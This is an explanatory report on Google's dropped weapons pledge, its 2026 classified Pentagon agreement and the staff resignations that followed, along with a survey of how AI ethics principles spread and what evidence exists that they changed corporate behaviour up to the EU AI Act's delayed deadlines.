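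James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in Google's blog post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Governments and standards bodies had meanwhile published common frameworks that companies could follow. They also cited global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. Companies and governments with democratic values, they wrote, should work together on AI that "supports national security". The post does not mention weapons or surveillance.

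Only the last reason, competition between states, does much to explain why Google needed to drop the pledge. It is a real argument for building weapons, whether or not one accepts it. A company that sells a general-purpose tool can't foresee every use of it, but the pledge's wording already allowed such tools. Common frameworks could replace the pledge only if they contained a similar limit, and the post does not say that any of them did. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared poor treatment by the Trump administration if it refused to make weapons, but said he had no inside information.

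DeepMind had made stronger commitments against military work than the rest of Google. It joined the company in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. In 2018, DeepMind and Hassabis signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. DeepMind staff had already asked Google in a letter to review military customers' use of their technology and to set up a new governance body. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

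### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their systems. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously applied only to foreign companies, and Anthropic sued.

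Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg for *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended an existing contract and opened Google's Gemini models to classified work. Google has not published it, but news reports, beginning with one in The Information, have quoted several of its terms:

- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
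- Both sides agree that the models are not meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control, and "should not be used" for either.
- Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Lawyers and other experts told Fortune that the second term, which looks like a limit, does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the military would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. But OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and other clauses might weaken that guarantee. Axios reported in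 *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that OpenAI also said it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms.

Even if a limit were binding, Google would have trouble checking that the military followed it. Classified networks aren't connected to Google's own systems, so the company can't see what the military asks its models or how it uses the answers, as The Next Web pointed out.

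Google maintains that it still follows its principles. In *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), a spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that providing access to its commercial models on standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The spokesperson cited logistics, translation and cybersecurity as examples of its government work, and said Google still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Hassabis said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

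Hassabis is right that the 2018 text included this test, but it also excluded weapons whether or not Google thought the benefits outweighed the harm. Hassabis had co-written the post announcing the version without that exclusion. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who resigned over the agreement, argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google can't weigh the benefits of a use against its harms if it doesn't know what the use is.

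The 2018 pledge might not have stopped this agreement, though. A reviewer could have approved Gemini as a general-purpose tool, since its principal purpose is not to injure people. The surveillance clause would have done little to prevent the agreement either.

Google still turned down some more specific military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its submission had been successful. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records that referred to an internal ethics review. The Next Web took this to mean that Google distinguishes between selling general access to its AI and building particular weapons. That distinction does limit what Google's own engineers build, but The Next Web doubted that it means much on classified networks.

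### The staff response

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, called on Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They asked him to reject all classified work, since harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". As in 2018, they also warned of damage to the company itself, which they called "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation and business, IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that about a thousand people eventually signed the appeal, compared with more than 4,000 for the Maven letter.

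Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but might give way to a few people it could hardly replace. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had also signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over each use of force and banned using AI for mass profiling. A review body would have reported to the chief scientist, and staff would have learned each year whether management had overruled it. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an assessment.

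Dean did sign a court brief in support of Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures on it made some Pentagon officials more worried that the company might withdraw again, as it had from Maven. The 2018 protest was therefore still affecting Google's military business eight years later, though not enough to prevent the agreement. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to leave, but this is a guess, and much of Turner's account rests on private conversations that outsiders can't check.

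Staff had less leverage than in 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened technology workers and that companies now hoped AI might replace some of them. She also said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. The Maven protest had begun on such a list. In 2026 Google never announced the agreement to its staff, and some employees did not know about the letter.

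Google's competitors had also accepted similar terms. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Pentagon's new name), lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. An employee who wanted to avoid military work had fewer other employers to choose from, and Google could argue that it was only doing what the rest of the industry did. Refusing had also become riskier. Google had given up little by leaving Maven and almost nothing by closing ATEAC, but in 2026 it could see from Anthropic's case that the government might punish a company for refusing.

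At least three people resigned over Google's military work in the following months. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, gave notice in June and said management had "lost its moral compass". Turner published his account in July and wrote that Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew to have left over the agreement. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London who had joined to work on electricity grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. She had stopped working the day after the Pentagon agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

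## How AI principles spread, and whether they changed anything

Google was one of dozens of organisations that published AI principles in 2018. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalled feeling early in 2018 that she was "hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day". She and her colleagues at the centre, part of Harvard University, later compared 36 prominent documents. Green dates 16 of them to 2018.

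### What the documents had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched more widely for AI principles documents. They started from four web pages that linked to such documents, ran Google searches on six phrases such as "AI principles", followed references from one document to the next, and added new releases until 23 April 2019. They found 84 documents, tagged the relevant passages and grouped the tags under eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

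| Principle | Documents (of 84) | An example of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: source code, use of data, limitations or something else |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether to rely on technical standards or on a right to challenge decisions |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Whether to avoid harm at all costs or weigh it against benefits |
| Responsibility | 60 | Whether only humans can be responsible, or an AI system too |
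| Privacy | 47 | Whether to protect it through technology, research or new law |

These counts make the agreement look deeper than it was. One company's promise to publish its source code and another's promise to explain its products in plain language would both count towards transparency. The principles can also conflict. For example, developers may want larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but this is hard to combine with giving people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues found no settled view on which principle should take priority.

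The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, while no African or South American country had one of its own. China is also missing from the list, but the researchers read only English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so they could easily have missed Chinese texts.

*Worldwide AI Ethics*, a later review by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), found a similar imbalance in a larger sample of 200 documents from 37 countries. The United States accounted for 58 documents and China for 11, while South America, Africa and Oceania together accounted for less than 4.5% of the total. The reviewers also could not read Chinese, and they warned against concluding that countries missing from the sample had no debate about AI ethics.

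In the sample, 98% of the documents were classed as soft law, meaning norms that organisations write down and publicly endorse but that courts cannot enforce. Even among government documents, fewer than a fifth proposed binding rules. Only 2% of the whole sample offered practical tools for applying the principles.

### Official texts and company lists

Companies and public bodies had different priorities. In the sample of 200, governments most often called for transparency, companies for reliability and civil society groups for fairness. Jobin and colleagues found that companies wrote about "fairness" and "bias" much more often than about discrimination. Companies tended to suggest technical fixes, while data protection offices and non-profits wanted audits. Public bodies paid particular attention to jobs.

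Three official or semi-official texts appeared within seven weeks in 2019. On 8 April, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The group set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. It also included a list of questions developers could use to check their own systems.

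On 22 May 2019 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and six other countries adopted five principles for AI. They also made five recommendations to governments, including investing in research and helping workers whose jobs would change. Three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles with Chinese universities and companies. The Beijing principles covered research, use and governance, and emphasised social harmony and international cooperation.

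Company lists mostly set out what one company would do, while these texts addressed everyone who builds, uses or governs AI. That gave them a wider reach but made it harder to say who had broken them. Google's list was stricter than all three in one respect, because Google had named four kinds of AI it would not build.

### AI safety and OpenAI's Charter

Concerns about very capable future systems were marginal. Corrêa and colleagues classed only three of their 200 documents as mainly about long-term risks. They put another 52% in a category that mixed short-term and long-term concerns, but that category included job losses and environmental damage, so it is a poor measure of interest in AI safety. In the earlier sample, "harm" usually meant discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury.

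Corrêa and colleagues suggest that people in AI may have thought the long-term problems were unreal or less urgent than others, or may not have known about them. A simpler reason may be that many of the organisations that wrote principles, such as Deutsche Telekom, a Finnish bank and several radiology societies, were not trying to build systems that would raise those problems.

The few exceptions included the Asilomar Principles, which covered superintelligence, and the Beijing principles, which encouraged continuing research into its risks. The most specific commitment came from OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, in the Charter it published on 9 April 2018. The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

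OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and called its duty to humanity its primary fiduciary duty.

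Few companies have publicly promised to give up a race they might win, and OpenAI's condition for doing so is unusually concrete. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed, and it planned to settle the details case by case. The same document also argued that OpenAI had to stay at the cutting edge to have any influence, which gave it a reason to keep racing until the condition was met.

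OpenAI's newer principles are looser than its Charter. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further, but he does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing. Under "adaptability" he reserves the right to change OpenAI's position and promises to be open about when and why it changes. He does not withdraw or mention the Charter.

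### What caused the spread

The Cambridge Analytica scandal can't have started the rise in principles documents. Jobin and colleagues dated 76 of the 84 documents they studied, and at least 39 of those appeared before the first newspaper reports of 17 March 2018. Six came out in 2016 and 24 in 2017. Earlier grievances may have contributed, since fairness researchers published principles for accountable algorithms in November 2016, six months after ProPublica's report on courtroom risk scores.

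The scandal and the protests that followed may have affected companies more than governments. Of the 16 company documents with a date, five appeared before 17 March 2018 and 11 afterwards, including ten between May and November 2018. Government agencies published nine before that date and about eight after it. The numbers are small, and companies may have copied one another once a few had published. Google is the clearest case of direct pressure, since its employees had demanded a written policy.

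Even before the scandal, companies had reason to expect regulation. In January 2017 a European Parliament report recommended that the Commission propose civil law rules on robotics. That October the chipmaker Intel published AI recommendations for policymakers, which suggests that it wanted to shape any new rules, though not necessarily to prevent them.

Industrial policy probably motivated governments more than scandal did. Several documents in the sample are national AI plans or chapters of them, from the United States in 2016, South Korea in 2017, and France and India in 2018. Governments that wanted their economies to adopt AI also needed the public to accept it.

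Technical progress lay behind all of this. Corrêa and colleagues begin their explanation with a neural network's victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest, after which the same methods spread quickly into sensitive areas of life. This progress explains why so many organisations had something to write principles about, but it was too gradual to explain why company documents clustered in 2018.

Readers cannot tell from an AI principles document alone why an organisation wrote it. Daniel Schiff and colleagues, who studied more than 80 such documents, proposed several motives, including social responsibility, competitive advantage and the wish to be seen as a leader. An organisation can have all of these motives at once.

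### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accused companies of ethics washing, or using the language of ethics to deflect criticism or regulation without changing what they did. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, made this accusation in The Intercept in December 2019. He argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI", partly by funding academics, to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. His experience is good evidence about one laboratory and its corporate partners, but weaker evidence about the trade unions, regulators and human rights groups that also wrote principles.

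The AI Now Institute's 2018 report, whose lead author was Meredith Whittaker, made the related criticism that companies' ethical codes had no real enforcement. It called for stronger outside oversight and protection for whistleblowers. Jobin and colleagues counted the report among their 84 documents because it contained recommendations, so their total includes work by some of the movement's critics.

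Green argues that principles such as "fairness" are too abstract to guide an engineer's work, and that the company boards meant to apply them usually can't veto a project. Companies also tend to treat ethics as a question of how to design a product well, and don't ask whether to build it at all. And they have commercial reasons to look ethical. Alphabet and Microsoft both told investors that products seen as unethical could damage their reputations and finances. Green cites an ethnographic study of Silicon Valley in which companies gave more weight to showing that they took ethics seriously than to changing their products.

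Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, explained the weakness by comparing AI with medicine. Many AI lists borrowed the principles of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. But doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and owe the patient a legal duty. They have a long professional tradition that helps them turn principles into practice, and they can lose their licence for misconduct. AI developers have no such common aim, and they mostly work for employers whose interests may differ from those of the people their systems affect. Professional societies in computing can do little to someone who breaks their codes of ethics.

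The comparison with medicine is persuasive about what AI lacked in 2019, but most of what was missing can be created. Medicine once had no licensing boards either, and a legislature can impose duties on a company even if its engineers never become a profession.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against the opposite mistake, which she called "ethics bashing". If critics treat all ethics as public relations, she argued, they accept the companies' shallow version of it and give up the moral reasoning they need to explain what the companies are doing wrong. Green partly agrees, since he distinguishes ethics as a field of inquiry from "tech ethics" as companies practise it. Bietti's argument is a defence of ethics as a field of inquiry, but it does not show that any company's list of principles had an effect.

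Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the EU expert group, called the group's guidelines ethics washing. He had helped draft "red lines" for them, including bans on lethal autonomous weapons and on governments scoring their citizens. After objections from within the group, which had many members from industry, the final text described such uses only as concerns.

### Evidence on behaviour

The most direct test of whether a written code of ethics changes decisions showed no observable effect. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 short scenarios about ethical problems in software to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, and compared their answers with those of a control group.

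The experiment tested only a brief reminder, though, not training or a company rule that managers enforce. The scenarios were hypothetical, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect. It also didn't test whether executives act differently after making a public promise, which would be embarrassing to break. Google's record on that is mixed. An internal ethics review may have contributed to its withdrawal from a military drone contest in 2026, but the company had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier.

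More recent research has looked at narrower promises. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 AI companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was about half of the maximum, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting their model weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to copy a system. Some may have had good reason to keep their security measures private, so a low score shows only that outsiders could not check whether a company had kept its word.

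Companies can also change their promises. OpenAI has rewritten its mission statement six times in nine years and removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

Some companies have put their commitments into legal documents. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all claim to benefit humanity. DeepMind's mission is a statement on its website, while Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, which is harder to change than a web page. But the certificate's wording, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", is as general as most of the principles of 2018.

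### From guidelines to the EU AI Act

Defenders of principles can make a stronger argument from the law that followed. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the researcher Elizabeth Seger argues that principles are a useful starting point for regulation because they give legislators a shared vocabulary.

The EU is the best example. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, a law that aims "to foster trustworthy AI in Europe", according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The phrase "trustworthy AI" had been in the title of the expert group's guidelines, and the Act's preamble refers to the group's seven requirements. Several became legal duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. The Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.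 The Act also bans social scoring, which was one of Metzinger's red lines.

The EU might well have regulated AI without the guidelines, since the European Parliament had asked for legislation more than two years before they appeared. The guidelines probably influenced the content of the AI Act more than the decision to legislate. Public bodies wrote the texts that connect the principles to the Act, so this history gives little support to the claim that companies' own lists prepared the way for it. If companies hoped that voluntary principles would prevent binding law altogether, they failed in Europe.

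Eight of the EU AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A ninth, on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026. But the duties for high-risk systems, which turn most of the guidelines into law, are not yet in force. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation delayed the main deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and gave some systems until August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect as planned on 2 August 2026.

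The delay was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, attributes the changes to a growing political debate about how to balance innovation and competitiveness against public protection. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the package because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only postponed this problem without fixing it. She objects to the duties themselves, so the dispute may well return before the new deadline.

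If an AI system rejects a job applicant in December 2026, the applicant can rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data, but not yet on the Act's requirements for human oversight and data quality. Those requirements will not apply until more than eight years after the expert group published its guidelines.
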